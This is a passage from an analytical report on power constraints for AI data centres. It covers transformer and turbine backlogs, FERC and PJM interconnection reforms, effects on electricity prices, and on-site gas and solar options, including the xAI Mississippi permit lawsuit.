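| Transformers that connect power plants to the grid | | 144 weeks in mid-2025 |
| High-voltage circuit breakers | 6–9 months before 2020 | 12–18 months in 2024–25 |
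| Switchgear | About 44 weeks | Over 60 weeks in May 2026 |

*Power Is the First AI Policy* (Kennedy, 2026) puts the wait for a transformer at four to five years but cites no source. That is about twice Wood Mackenzie's average, though it may be true of the very largest units, for which Virtue Market Research gives 30 to more than 50 months.

A 2031 delivery date for a new turbine order makes sense if GE Vernova, one of the three big manufacturers, expands as planned. The company had 116 GW under contract in July 2026, made up of 53 GW of orders and 63 GW of reservations, which hold a customer's place in the production schedule (GE Vernova, 2026). It plans to reach an output of 20 GW a year in 2026, 24 GW in 2028 and 30 GW in 2030 (Turbomachinery Magazine, 2026). If output rises steadily between those dates, the company will need until about the end of 2030 to build everything under contract.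 However, it shipped only 3 GW in the second quarter of 2026, a rate of 12 GW a year.

A customer can't save much time by switching to another turbine maker. Siemens Energy had a backlog of 69 GW and Mitsubishi had 35 GW of large turbines on order, according to Jaffe. A Siemens Energy executive told S&P Global that the company had no free slots until its 2028 financial year, and that those for 2029 and 2030 were filling quickly. CSIS says that building a gas plant can take as little as a year once the equipment arrives.

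Manufacturers of grid equipment say shortages of raw materials and skilled workers have kept them from expanding faster, according to Wood Mackenzie's *Making the connection* (2025). For example, transformer cores need a special steel that only one American company makes, according to Enki AI. Manufacturers also have commercial reasons for caution. Years of flat electricity demand gave them little reason to keep spare factories, and a factory built for today's orders could stand idle if the AI boom ends. The shortage is also profitable for them. Wood Mackenzie's *4 years into a difficult transformers market in the US* reports that their profit margins on power transformers have risen fourfold. High margins normally encourage companies to expand, but a company that expands too much loses those margins.

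The shortage of grid equipment may have begun to ease. Power Peak Digest's *Global transformer supply constraints show signs of easing*, from June 2026, cites the research firm Rystad Energy as finding that manufacturers were adding capacity and buyers were turning to Turkey, China, South Korea and India. Prices and waits were still above their pre-2020 levels, but they were rising more slowly and may have passed their peak in some regions. However, the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*, also from 2026, reports that supplies of transformers and gas turbines had tightened over the previous year. The two reports could both be right if the shortage peaked recently, although order books for gas turbines were still growing in the summer.

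### How many projects are late, and why

In 2026 many articles reported that about half of American data centre projects faced delay or cancellation, and the claim became stronger as it was repeated. In July, Patrizio (2026) wrote in *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026* that this share of one year's capacity "could be delayed". In August, Raman wrote that up to half of all planned developments were at risk of delay or cancellation, citing a Bloomberg analysis by way of the *Economic Times*. By October, KRDO was claiming in the headline of *Tech companies need more data centers* (2026) that nearly half of all planned projects had already been delayed or cancelled.

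The two versions of the claim differ by a factor of about twenty. Kennedy gives the capacity planned for 2026 as 12 GW, with nearly half of it, or roughly 6 GW, facing delay or cancellation. Developers' plans for all years came to 241 GW at the end of 2025, according to Wood Mackenzie figures in Munis (2026), *'A bend in the trajectory'*, and half of that would be about 120 GW. The smaller claim is more believable, but it also mixes delays with cancellations, and a data centre that opens three months late limits computing much less than one that never opens.

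None of these articles measures how much of the delay is due to power. Kennedy blames "power hardware" for the whole shortfall but cites no source. Raman lists old grids, equipment backlogs, overloaded utilities and local opposition, but doesn't say how much each contributes. These contributions would be hard to separate even with good data, because one project can have several problems at once. If a site is waiting for a transformer and has also failed to find a tenant, the lack of a transformer isn't necessarily what delayed it. Developers also have a reason to blame the grid, since admitting to weak demand or a lack of money could scare off investors.

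Other causes include local opposition and shortages of skilled labour and equipment. Martucci (2026), in *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles*, says these threaten even projects that big technology companies back. Wood Mackenzie found that developers added 25 GW of new plans in the last quarter of 2025, half as much as in the quarter before. Its analyst Ben Hertz-Shargel blamed utilities' lack of grid and generating capacity, but he also questioned whether data centres would earn enough to justify the spending. Only a third of the 241 GW planned was under active development, and he expected much of the rest never to be built. Wilden (2026), in *Data center slowdown would raise risks for utility investments*, reports an estimate by the analytics firm Orennia that the November 2026 midterm elections put 191 GW of planned capacity at new political risk,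 mostly in Texas, Ohio and Georgia.

### Attempts to shorten the queues

Most of the earlier reforms were for power plants. Operators raised deposits and began studying connection requests in groups. PJM now also lets the owner of a retiring plant transfer its grid rights to a replacement, and new equipment use spare capacity in an existing plant's connection (PJM, 2026). In June 2026, FERC approved a faster track in PJM for up to ten large power plants a year (FERC, 2026).

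The Texas grid operator, ERCOT, goes further by connecting power plants before the wider grid upgrades are complete, on the condition that they reduce their output when lines are full. ERCOT connects plants faster than any other American operator, and Works in Progress credits much of that speed to this "connect and manage" approach. Other grids offer something similar, but developers have chosen the slower, firm kind of connection for 87% of the capacity in those grids' queues, because only plants with firm connections can earn payments for being available at peak demand. The article proposes auctioning places in a fast queue, since developers know better than officials whether their projects are likely to succeed. But bids would also reflect how much money a developer has, so an auction might favour large companies over useful plants.

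Federal action on large users began in October 2025, when the Secretary of Energy asked FERC to consider standard procedures for connecting them. On 18 June 2026, FERC ordered all six regional operators under its authority, which do not include ERCOT, to justify or change their rules for large users. It cited the Southwest Power Pool, which runs the grid on the central plains, as a model. That operator has a quick process for power plants that serve a large user no more than two substations away. It can also connect the user on interruptible terms for up to seven years while upgrades are under way.

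The orders did not immediately change any operator's rules, nor did they prescribe new ones, as Foley & Lardner's *FERC Issues Six Tailored "Show Cause" Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection* notes. Sorg and Paullin (2026), in *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules*, report that FERC stopped short of what the Trump administration wanted. But Commissioner David LaCerte warned that FERC would dictate solutions if the operators failed to find their own, according to Howland (2026), in *6 takeaways from FERC's data center interconnection decision*.

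In October 2026 FERC also rejected most of a plan that would have let PJM cut supply to new large users during shortages if they had not brought matching new generation. FERC found that the plan intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*).

PJM followed with a broader proposal, called Fast Energization, on 16 November. Under it, PJM would study power plants and large users together for the first time, require money and proof of readiness earlier, and cut the expected study time from two years to one. Joint studies could also save money, because a power plant can directly supply a data centre that connects nearby, and the grid may then need fewer upgrades than separate studies would suggest.

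In *The Mid-Atlantic region needs energy solutions*, Miller (2026) of the Corporate Energy Buyers Association, which represents large users of electricity, objects that the plan would slow down both power plants and customers. Withdrawals could plausibly spread further, because a cancelled data centre could force PJM to restudy a power plant, and vice versa. Faster studies would also not relieve the equipment shortage. A power transformer that takes 128 weeks to arrive already takes longer than PJM's two-year study, and a developer who waits for the study results before ordering one would still need about three and a half years under the new plan. PJM (2026) acknowledges that neither power plants nor transmission are arriving fast enough, and describes the speed of the studies as the part its planners can influence. It has asked FERC to decide within 120 days, or by mid-March 2027.

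## Does computing compete with the electrification of transport, heating and industry?

Electrification means replacing fuels with electricity, as when a household buys an electric car and a heat pump, or a factory swaps a gas furnace for an electric one. These new uses need the same lines, transformers and power plants that data centres are waiting for. How much the two compete varies between countries, and even more between places within a country.

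### Who will use the new electricity

The IEA's *The Age of Electricity has arrived, underpinned by strong demand growth* forecasts that world electricity demand will rise from 28,200 TWh in 2025 to 33,600 TWh in 2030. Transport accounts for a little over 10% of the increase. Buildings, where the IEA counts data centres, account for 49%, and the rest is mainly industry. If data centres grow from 485 to 950 TWh, as the IEA expects, they will account for about 9% of the total increase.

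The table gives the IEA's regional forecasts. The data centre shares for the world and China are the IEA's separate data centre forecasts divided by these totals.

| Region | Growth, 2025–2030 | Data centres' share | Other large sources of growth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| World | 5,400 TWh | About 9% | Industry, air conditioning, electric vehicles |
| China | 2,600 TWh | About 7% | Industry |
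| India | Over 570 TWh | Not stated | Industry (a third), cooling (over 20%) |
| United States | Over 420 TWh | About 50% | Cooling, heat pumps, new factories |
| European Union | About 300 TWh | Not stated | Transport (over 100 TWh) |

Data centres dominate the American figure partly because the United States has almost half of the world's data centre load, and partly because the rest of American demand is growing slowly, by only about 1% a year in the IEA's forecast. Electricity's share of final energy use has stayed just above 20% in the United States, while in China it has doubled since 2005 and now exceeds 27%. American electrification was slow long before the AI boom, so data centres can't be the main cause.

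The 50% could be too low. Berkeley Lab's reference case projects that American data centres will add 415 TWh of demand by 2030, about as much growth as the IEA expects from the whole American economy. If Berkeley Lab is right about data centres and the IEA is right about everything else, data centres would account for two-thirds of the growth in American electricity demand.

Forecasts for 2035 are much rougher. In the IEA's scenarios, the world's data centres use 700 to 1,700 TWh that year. If total demand kept growing at 3.6% a year, data centres would account for 2% to 10% of the growth since 2025. *From Barrier to Bridge* cites an estimate that the switch to electric vehicles will add roughly 1,100 TWh a year worldwide, but gives no date for it. For the United States, a Berkeley Lab slide published by IPPSR, a policy institute at Michigan State University, suggests that data centres could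 add about 100 GW by the mid-2030s. If that is capacity and it runs at half load on average, it would use about 440 TWh a year. The whole country used 4,051 TWh in 2025, according to the Center on Global Energy Policy's *The Effects of Load Growth on Electricity Prices in the United States*.

### Competition for lines, equipment and workers

National totals don't show much of the problem, because a heat pump in Ohio doesn't compete with a data centre in Oregon for room on a power line. In *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices*, Zhou, Xia and colleagues (2026) added the same 5 GW load at six places in a model of the Texas grid. With no new lines or plants, a load at Houston left about 35 GWh of demand unmet between May and October. At Childress, a small town in the north-west of the state, 18.7 TWh went unmet, more than 500 times as much and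 85% of what the new load would have used.

In West London, data centres have helped delay grid connections for other users. They clustered along the M4 motorway, and from 2022 some housing developers in the area learned that they might have to wait until 2037 for an electricity connection. Marciniak (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, draws on a London Assembly report which says that the first-come, first-served queue also delayed local businesses. Population growth, other development and electrification were using up capacity too, but in such a queue a few large applicants can take capacity that thousands of homes would have needed.

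Transformers and skilled workers can move, so competition for them extends well beyond one town. A transformer maker that is booked more than two years ahead can't quickly supply both a data centre and a depot for electric buses. Data centre developers are probably better placed to reserve equipment early because, as Ostrovsky notes, electricity is a small part of their costs next to chips. Some of the factories that electrification depends on also use a lot of electricity. Works in Progress reports that the biggest American battery plants draw 115 MW.

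### Cars can wait until night

The cluster of 100,000 chips described earlier would use about 2.6 TWh a year at full power, enough to run roughly 850,000 electric cars if each used 3,000 kWh a year. The cluster would draw a steady 293 MW, whereas the strain the cars put on the grid would depend on when they charged. If they all began charging at 7 kW when their owners got home, they would draw 6 GW, twenty times as much as the cluster. If they took turns over eight hours of the night, they would draw about 0.9 GW and add nothing to the evening peak.

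Grids already rely on people using electricity at different times. *From Barrier to Bridge* reports that the peak on a residential line is typically 30% to 70% below the sum of its customers' individual peaks. But heat pump use is harder to shift to other times than car charging, because almost every house needs heat on the coldest evenings.

Most drivers also have little reason to wait until night to charge. In an example from Works in Progress, the 4 kWh used by a clothes dryer can cost anywhere from minus $0.12 to $20 wholesale, but a customer on a flat rate always pays $0.64. Cars will mostly charge at night only if prices give drivers a reason to wait or software schedules the charging.

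A data centre adds to peak electricity demand unless its operator can cut its load during peak hours. In Zhou and colleagues' model, existing Texas demand varies between 35 and 85 GW, and the data centres developers have announced for 2030 add 33 to 38 GW at all hours.

Ireland has dealt with this by making new data centres supply part of the electricity they use. Data centres went from 5% of Irish electricity demand in 2015 to 22% in 2024, and contracts already signed could take them to 31% by 2034. The regulator now requires new data centres to provide generation or storage equal to the maximum power they request from the grid, and to develop additional renewable supply. The grid companies must also consider whether a site is in a congested area. Marciniak reports these rules but gives no evidence of how they have worked. The rules should protect other users when demand peaks, but a data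 centre that builds its own gas plant still competes with other buyers for turbines.

### When a new user lowers the price

Data centres can also raise or lower the bills of people who never apply for a connection. Suppose a utility sells 10 TWh a year. Its plants and lines cost $1 billion a year however much it sells, and fuel costs 4 cents per kWh, so it charges everyone 14 cents. A data centre then buys another 1 TWh. If the utility has spare capacity, it can spread the $1 billion over 11 TWh and cut the price to 13.1 cents. If it has to spend $200 million a year on new plants and lines, the price rises to 14.9 cents, while if it has to spend $100 million, the price stays at 14 cents.

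Until 2024, most of the United States seems to have had spare power capacity. According to the American Public Power Association, a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory study found that between 2019 and 2024, inflation-adjusted electricity prices fell in the states where demand grew fastest and generally rose in those where it shrank. That is a correlation, and data centre developers may have picked states where power was cheap and likely to stay so.

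Watten, Bistline and Blanford (2026), in the EPRI study *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?*, tried to remove that problem by using the 1947 plan for the interstate highways. Data centres need fast fibre, and companies laid much of America's fibre-optic cable along these highways. States with more miles in the plan therefore attracted more data centres, for a reason unrelated to electricity prices in the 2010s. Using only the differences in data centre growth that the plan predicts, the researchers found that 10% more data centre capacity lowered household electricity prices by about 0.4%. The average household lived in a state where capacity grew 160% from 2019 to 2024, which would have cut its price by about 6%.

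The method works only if the highway plan affects electricity prices solely through data centres, after controlling for population and GDP. The plan is also a fairly weak predictor of where data centres were built, so I would trust the direction of the result more than its size.

### Why the PJM figures look so different

PJM pays power plants in advance for promising to be available. It forecasts peak demand, adds a margin and holds a capacity auction in which every plant it accepts gets the price of the most expensive one. A small increase in demand can therefore raise the price of all the capacity. If 100 GW costs $100 per MW per day, the yearly bill is $3.65 billion. If another 5 GW raises the price to $300, the bill is $11.5 billion.

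PJM's independent market monitor, Monitoring Analytics (2026), estimates the effect of data centres by comparing each auction's cost with what it would have been without their existing and forecast load. It estimates that data centres added $7.3 billion, or 82%, for the year starting in June 2026. For the auction held in July 2026, the monitor attributed $6.3 billion of the $16.4 billion total to data centres, according to *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs* (Howland, 2026). Carrier Management (2026) describes the same result as an increase of more than 60%. The $6.3 billion is 38% of the actual cost and 62% of the cost without data centres.

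Much of this money is for data centres that don't exist yet. In the December 2025 auction, these unbuilt centres accounted for $6.2 billion of the $6.5 billion that the monitor attributed to data centres, Utility Dive reports. Customers may pay for capacity to serve projects that developers later cancel.

A shortage also depends on supply. Works in Progress reports that PJM's capacity cost jumped from $2.2 billion to $14.7 billion in one year, and that it would have been 63% lower if 30% of the renewable projects stuck in PJM's queue had connected. Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *Full of Cold Air*, blame PJM itself, and estimate that errors in its grid model cost customers $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. They work for SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells data on the AI industry. These explanations can all be partly true. Removing the data centres or connecting the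 waiting plants would each have lowered the price, so the shares attributed to each cause can add up to more than 100%.

The state comparisons stop in 2024, before the expensive auctions took effect, and they use the full retail price. The auction figures cover only capacity, which is one part of that price. Data centres made up 9% of PJM's total wholesale costs in the first part of 2026, according to *Data center load made up 9% of PJM wholesale costs* (Howland, 2026). E3's *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026) also notes that the Berkeley pattern of growing demand and falling prices did not hold in PJM.

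Retail electricity prices rose 2.5% faster than inflation in 2025. Storrow (2026), in *Electricity prices outpace inflation as data centers proliferate*, calls this a possible turning point in the national pattern. Donohoo-Vallett, King and colleagues of the Rhodium Group list data centres as one cause among several, along with gas prices, spending on power lines, storm repairs and wildfire prevention.

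In Zhou and colleagues' model of Texas, household electricity prices rise by 1.64 cents per kWh in the peak season if developers complete all 38.9 GW of announced data centre projects by 2030. That is about a tenth of the average American rate. Allowing new gas plants beside the data centres reduces the increase to 0.92 cents. If the 1.64 cents applied all year, running an electric car that uses 3,000 kWh annually would cost $49 more, which is unlikely to put many buyers off. Where gas is cheap, the increase could deter more heat pump buyers.

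Large users might even help electrification in the long run. Their steady new demand gives investors a reason to build plants and lines, and Watten and colleagues argue that new plants tend to be cheaper than the existing mix. They expect electric cars and heat pumps to lower average prices in the same way. But large users help only if companies can build new capacity affordably and the data centres stay long enough to pay for it. *Data Center Agglomeration and Power Infrastructure Capacity in the United States* (2026), which follows counties from 2010 to 2024, finds a construction lag of about three years after the first data centre arrives.

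### Public opposition and who pays

Local opposition can stop a data centre that has chips, money and a grid connection. Roughly 70% of Americans oppose having one built near them, according to a poll that Watten and colleagues cite. State legislators have introduced bans on new construction, and many cities and towns have passed moratoria. A state ban would be harder to avoid than a local moratorium, which may only move a project to the next county and so probably affects the developer more than it affects total computing.

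Electricity bills are a central complaint, and charging data centres the full cost of serving them doesn't resolve it. A study for Virginia's legislature found that data centres were already paying that cost under existing rates, but estimated that future demand could still add $14 to $37 a month to the generation and transmission costs of a typical household served by the utility Dominion. All customers share the cost of new plants and lines, and they all pay more for power when it is scarce.

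Utilities and regulators have responded with special tariffs for large users, such as AEP Ohio's stricter terms. In March 2026, seven large technology companies signed the White House's Ratepayer Protection Pledge, which aims to keep the cost of data centres off other customers' bills. Paying for grid upgrades would cover only part of that cost. In the Texas model, transmission charges cause 32% of the increase for households, and higher wholesale prices cause the other 68%. To lower wholesale prices, the companies would have to add new supply or use less electricity when demand peaks.

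Monitoring Analytics (2026) has proposed making new data centres in PJM pay for dedicated power plants under 15-year contracts. PJM's main auctions would then exclude data centres that did not exist on 1 June 2026. PJM plans its own extra auction to cover the shortfall, but *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall* (Howland, 2026) reports that the plan's success depends on states protecting their retail customers from cost shifts. In November, Monitoring Analytics and state ratepayer advocates asked PJM to delay its December auction until it had removed data centres from the forecast, according to *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction* (Howland, 2026).

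Even a perfect payment scheme would not resolve the complaints about noise, water and air pollution. It could make some of them worse, because a developer that builds its own gas plant to spare other customers the cost also puts the turbines closer to the neighbours.

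## How do developers get power without waiting for the grid?

Developers can avoid waiting years for a grid connection by building a power plant next to the data centre. In 2025, data centre companies signed power purchase agreements (PPAs), which are long-term contracts to buy a plant's electricity, covering more than 40 TWh of renewable electricity (IEA, 2026). PPAs don't avoid the wait, because the electricity normally still reaches the data centre through the grid.

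On-site generation today mostly means burning natural gas. Some developers use it as "bridge power", which runs the data centre until the grid connection arrives and then becomes its backup. Others plan to stay off the grid for good. (Some also plan on-site reactors, but the first commercial small ones are unlikely before about 2030.)

Developers pay for private power plants because computing earns far more than electricity costs. Pandey, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel (2025), in *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis*, estimate that an AI cloud brings in $10–12 million a year per megawatt. At that rate, starting up a 200 MW site six months early would bring in at least $1 billion more. If on-site electricity cost 14 cents per kWh more than grid electricity, the extra bill would be about $1.2 million a year per megawatt, roughly a tenth of the revenue.

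### Turbines, engines, fuel cells and solar panels

The table compares the main options. Most of its gas figures come from Pandey and colleagues at the research firm SemiAnalysis, and the turbine reliability figure comes from the IEA. The solar figures come from *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues, 2026).

| | Small gas turbines | Gas engines | Fuel cells | Solar panels with batteries |
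| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Time to build | 12–36 months for delivery, then a few weeks | 15–24 months for delivery, then up to 10 months for the larger ones | Weeks to install after delivery | About 24 months |
| Cost | $1,500–2,000 per kW | $1,700–2,000 per kW | $3,000–4,000 per kW | 27 cents per kWh in West Texas, over the plant's life |
| Reliability | Each turbine available 85–95% of the year | Many small units, so one failure matters little | Cell stacks need replacing every 5–6 years | Depends on the longest cloudy spell |
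| Emissions on site | Carbon dioxide, nitrogen oxides | Carbon dioxide, nitrogen oxides | Carbon dioxide, little else | None |
| Following the load | 5–20 minutes from cold to full power | About 10 minutes | Main supplier publishes no figure | Batteries respond almost instantly |

Many of the small turbines are jet engines adapted to drive a generator. They produce 30 to 60 MW each, and some fit on a pair of lorry trailers. Large power stations burn gas more efficiently because they use the hot exhaust to make steam for a second turbine. But such a plant takes 24 to 30 months to build and test, not counting the wait for its turbines.

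Gas engines work like car engines but can be 14 metres long. They waste less fuel than turbines at part load and cope better with heat and dust. Their drawback is that a large plant needs many of them. Pandey and colleagues calculate that a 2 GW plant made of 5 MW engines would need about 500, and that mechanics would have to carry out almost 40 services a week.

A fuel cell gets electricity from gas without burning it. Oxygen ions pass through a ceramic layer and combine with hydrogen from the gas, which produces water, carbon dioxide and a current. Because nothing burns, the cell emits almost no smog-forming pollution, so air permits are easier to get. It still emits about 0.35 kg of carbon dioxide per kWh, compared with about 0.45 kg for a simple gas turbine, based on the efficiencies the two sources give. The largest fuel cell plants operating at the end of 2025 produced only tens of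 megawatts.

Developers often buy whatever generating equipment is available. Meta's Socrates South plant in Ohio, for example, combines 15 turbines of three types with 15 engines. Pandey and colleagues think the supplier that can promise early delivery usually wins the order, "regardless of most other specs".

### Spare machines and sudden swings

A private plant needs its own spare generators. On a grid, hundreds of generators share the load, so one can fail without customers noticing.

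Suppose a site needs 200 MW and its owner buys 30 MW turbines, each available 95% of the time. Seven turbines can carry the load, but all seven will be available at once only 70% of the time (0.95⁷). With nine turbines, at least seven are available 99.2% of the time. With ten, this rises to 99.9%, but the owner has bought 300 MW of turbines for a 200 MW load. If each turbine is available only 85% of the time, nine turbines can carry the load 86% of the time.

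This assumes that turbines fail independently and that nobody schedules maintenance for quiet periods. The IEA's more detailed calculation gives a similar result, with a 1 GW data centre needing 1.3 to 1.7 GW of turbines, or more, to match the reliability operators normally want. Spare turbines don't help if the site's only gas pipeline fails, so the owner also needs a second fuel, such as diesel.

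All this idle equipment is expensive. The IEA estimates that on-site electricity costs 18 to 22 cents per kWh when turbines are available 85% of the time, while large industrial users in Texas and Louisiana can pay as little as 6 cents for grid power. On-site power would cost 19 to 30 cents in Europe, where gas cost about $12 per million BTU in 2025. That largely explains why developers are building almost all of these plants in the United States.

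Training clusters can manage with fewer spare generators because chip and cable failures already interrupt them, and a job can restart from its last saved point. Pandey and colleagues report that xAI and the builders of OpenAI's Abilene site installed less spare capacity than usual for this reason.

Training causes sudden load swings, which are harder to handle without a grid to absorb them. In one case the IEA cites, a block of AI servers went from 6 MW to 30 MW in a quarter of a second. A running turbine of the jet-engine type can change its output by about half its rating per minute, so a 50 MW machine would need nearly a minute to match that increase. A battery can fill the gap with only about 0.2 MWh, since the shortfall starts at 24 MW and shrinks to zero over 58 seconds. Heavy flywheels can also cover such gaps for up to half a minute. The IEA expects batteries at data centres, not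 counting the short-term backup units that most sites already have, to grow from about 5 GW in 2025 to 20–25 GW in 2030.

### xAI in Memphis

xAI, which is now part of SpaceX, made on-site gas famous in 2024 by building a cluster of 100,000 GPUs in Memphis, Tennessee, in four months. It didn't wait for new turbines. Pandey and colleagues write that it rented 16 MW turbines small enough for ordinary lorries to carry, and added 34 truck-mounted engine units from the power company VoltaGrid. Tesla batteries smoothed out the swings. More than 400 MW of gas turbines powered the site in 2024 and 2025, according to the IEA, and xAI scaled them back after it got a 150 MW grid connection.

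For its second cluster, Colossus 2, xAI put the power plant just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. Pandey and colleagues present this as a way to improve the odds of an early permit, since Tennessee couldn't issue one in time. The NAACP (2026), a civil rights organisation, alleges in a lawsuit filed that April that xAI installed 27 turbines there between August and December 2025 without the permits that federal air pollution law requires. According to the complaint, as reported by Stan (2026) in *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*, the turbines can produce at least 495 MW and could emit roughly 1,700 tons a year of nitrogen oxides, which help form smog. Nobody has measured the plant's actual emissions.

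xAI had some official support for its position. Mississippi's regulator told the company in July 2025 that the turbines needed no permits, because each one sat on a trailer and would stay for less than a year. The plaintiffs replied that each turbine weighs 200,000 pounds and is over 100 feet long, as Bloomberg Government's *NAACP Asks Judge to Order Elon Musk's xAI to Shut Down* (2026) reports. Meanwhile xAI added more turbines without permits, according to Earthjustice's *NAACP Asks Court for Emergency Action to Stop Illegal Air Pollution*. Earthjustice is one of the groups representing the NAACP, so its account is one side's.

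In March 2026 the state approved air permits for a permanent gas plant at the site. Our Tupelo reports that xAI expects to finish it in early 2027 and to use the mobile turbines until then.

In June the Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the turbines power Grok, an AI model that the Pentagon says it depends on (IBTimes UK, *Elon Musk's xAI Gets Trump DOJ Backing*). xAI told the court that without the plant Grok "would largely cease to function" (Benzinga, 2026). The court refused the department's request on 19 October, and the department also filed a claim against the NAACP, seeking a declaration that it can end such a suit (Moltzen, 2026, *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI*). On 30 October Judge Debra Brown rejected xAI's own request to dismiss the case. She found that the state regulator's view did not bind the court and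 that the plant is not a mobile source under the federal rules.

The NAACP is seeking penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation. If the court counted one violation per turbine, the maximum for 27 turbines would be about $1.2 billion a year. By Pandey and colleagues' lower estimate, 495 MW of AI computing brings in about $5 billion a year. Not all of that revenue is profit, but it isn't obvious that even the maximum fine would have made waiting for permits the better business decision. An order to shut down the turbines would threaten xAI much more than the fine.

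### Most planned gas plants are still plans

Few developers have repeated what xAI did. The IEA puts planned on-site gas capacity for data centres at more than 100 GW worldwide. It used satellite images to follow 63 of the projects, with a combined capacity of 50 GW:

| Stage | February 2025 | February 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Construction not started | Nearly 90% | 75% |
| Preparing the site | 1% | 10% |
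| Buildings visible | 6% | 11% |
| Complete or nearly so | 5% | 5% |

About a fifth of the capacity was under construction by February 2026, but the completed share hadn't changed in a year. The images are now ten months old, and some of the sites that had buildings then may be running today. Even so, 75% of the 50 GW was still bare ground in the images, which leaves a lot of capacity to build.

Turbine orders also suggest that many of the plans are tentative. American buyers ordered about 54 GW of gas turbines in 2025, a boom year, and the IEA could link only around 10% of that, or about 5 GW, directly to data centres. Engines and fuel cells will fill some of the gap, and developers may have ordered turbines through other companies, but these probably don't add enough to account for 100 GW.

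xAI succeeded partly because it was early. The stock of turbines for rent is limited, and a company that needs new ones joins the manufacturers' queues. An air permit can take a year or more even in Texas, Pandey and colleagues note. The IEA concludes that on-site gas isn't clearly a faster route for data centres at scale. It expects 15 to 27 GW of on-site gas worldwide by 2030, which would serve only 9 to 20 GW of demand once the spares are set aside. On-site projects would then cover 6% to 13% of the growth in American data centre capacity, and the grid would have to supply most of the rest.

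### Putting a price on delay

Newkirk and colleagues, from Carnegie Mellon and Berkeley, worked out which power source is cheapest if delay counts as a cost. They modelled four ways to power the same data centre at 4,317 locations across the continental United States:

- solar panels and batteries that supply alternating current (AC)
- solar panels and batteries that supply direct current (DC)
- a gas plant with diesel backup and no grid connection
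- an ordinary grid connection

At each location, all four systems had to power the same chips and meet the same cooling needs. The standard case is 100,000 Nvidia H100 processors, which train models almost continuously and need a power system built for about 131 MW. The off-grid systems had to meet the full load for at least 99% of the hours in a year, so they could fall short for up to 88 hours.

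In the model, solar took two years to build and gas took four. The wait for the grid ranged from two and a half to five years, depending on the state.

The usual measure for comparing power sources is the levelised cost. It divides everything a plant costs over its life by all the electricity it delivers. Newkirk and colleagues add the computing lost while the chips wait for power:

speed-adjusted cost = (building cost + running cost + value of lost computing) ÷ electricity delivered

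The value of lost computing is the number of chips, times the hours they wait, times the hourly rental price per chip. The calculation uses $2.40, the market price for an H100 in May 2025. The full formula also discounts future costs and electricity by 7% per year.

This simplified example leaves out discounting. A company has 100,000 chips that each need 1 kW, including cooling. A year's delay costs 100,000 chips × 8,760 hours × $2.40 per chip-hour, or $2.1 billion. The company can get solar power in two years at 27 cents per kWh or grid power in five years at 6 cents. It compares the two over the 27 years from the start of construction.

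| | Solar with batteries | Grid |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Years waiting | 2 | 5 |
| Years running | 25 | 22 |
| Electricity used | 21.9 TWh | 19.3 TWh |
| Cost of electricity | $5.9 billion | $1.2 billion |
| Value of lost computing | $4.2 billion | $10.5 billion |
| Speed-adjusted cost | 46 cents per kWh | 61 cents per kWh |

Solar has the lower speed-adjusted cost, even though its electricity costs more than four times as much as the grid's. A kilowatt-hour that costs 27 cents runs a chip for an hour, and that hour is worth $2.40. If the grid connection took only three years, the grid's speed-adjusted cost would fall to 36 cents, below solar's.

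In the full model, the grid is generally cheapest on the ordinary levelised cost. After the adjustment, DC solar with batteries is cheapest in 85% of locations and the grid in the other 15%. The grid is cheapest in places like East Texas and Georgia, which have cheap power and waits of about three years, and in Maine, which has poor sunshine but the shortest wait in the country. Gas is cheapest almost nowhere, because places with cheap gas tend to have cheap grid electricity too. If developers can build gas plants in three years rather than four, solar is cheapest in only 55% of locations, gas in 35% and the grid in 9%.

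Electricity from DC systems costs an average of 9 cents per kWh (18%) less than electricity from AC systems. Solar panels, batteries and chips all use direct current, so an all-DC site doesn't need equipment to convert it to AC and back. It also loses less electricity, so it needs fewer panels and batteries.

The cost of off-grid solar power depends mostly on the worst five days of the year rather than on average sunshine, because the batteries have to last through the longest cloudy spell. Newkirk and colleagues compare a dry site in western Colorado with a foggy one in northern California. Both get about the same sunlight over the year, but power costs 21 cents per kWh in Colorado and 61 cents in California.

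### What the solar result depends on

The most important assumption is the value of a delayed chip, which Newkirk and colleagues set at $2.40 per chip-hour. They find that solar and the grid break even at a median of $1.61, so the assumption leaves some room for error. They call $2.40 a floor because a company that can't get that much value from a chip could rent it out instead.

That argument holds for a company that already owns the chips. But a developer can arrange for its chips to arrive when the power does, so it doesn't pay for idle chips and the delay costs it only the profit it would have made. If that profit were 60 cents per chip-hour, the example above would come out at 32 cents for solar and 20 cents for the grid. Companies racing to release a better model may value an early start at much more than the rental price, so the right number could be above or below $1.61.

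The time needed for gas matters nearly as much. The model's four years consist of a three-year wait for a turbine, plus the construction that can't start without it. Pandey and colleagues estimate that small turbines take one to three years to deliver and a few weeks to install, which would make even the three-year case somewhat slow. The model also leaves out rented turbines, gas engines, fuel cells, and the option of running on gas for two years before joining the grid. xAI took that last option in Memphis, and it was faster than any of the four systems.

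The grid waiting times are for power plants seeking to connect, because nobody has comparable data for large users. The estimated grid costs are probably too low, since the model leaves out the new lines and substations that a large user may need.

Solar also has practical problems. The example's 100 MW load would need at least 400 MW of panels at a capacity factor of 25%, before adding extra for cloudy weeks. At the model's 4.2 acres per megawatt, those panels would take up about 1,700 acres. The model assumes that developers can get this land without delay and that there is a mature supply of DC equipment, though some of that equipment isn't yet on the market. Nobody has tested an all-DC system of more than 100 MW.

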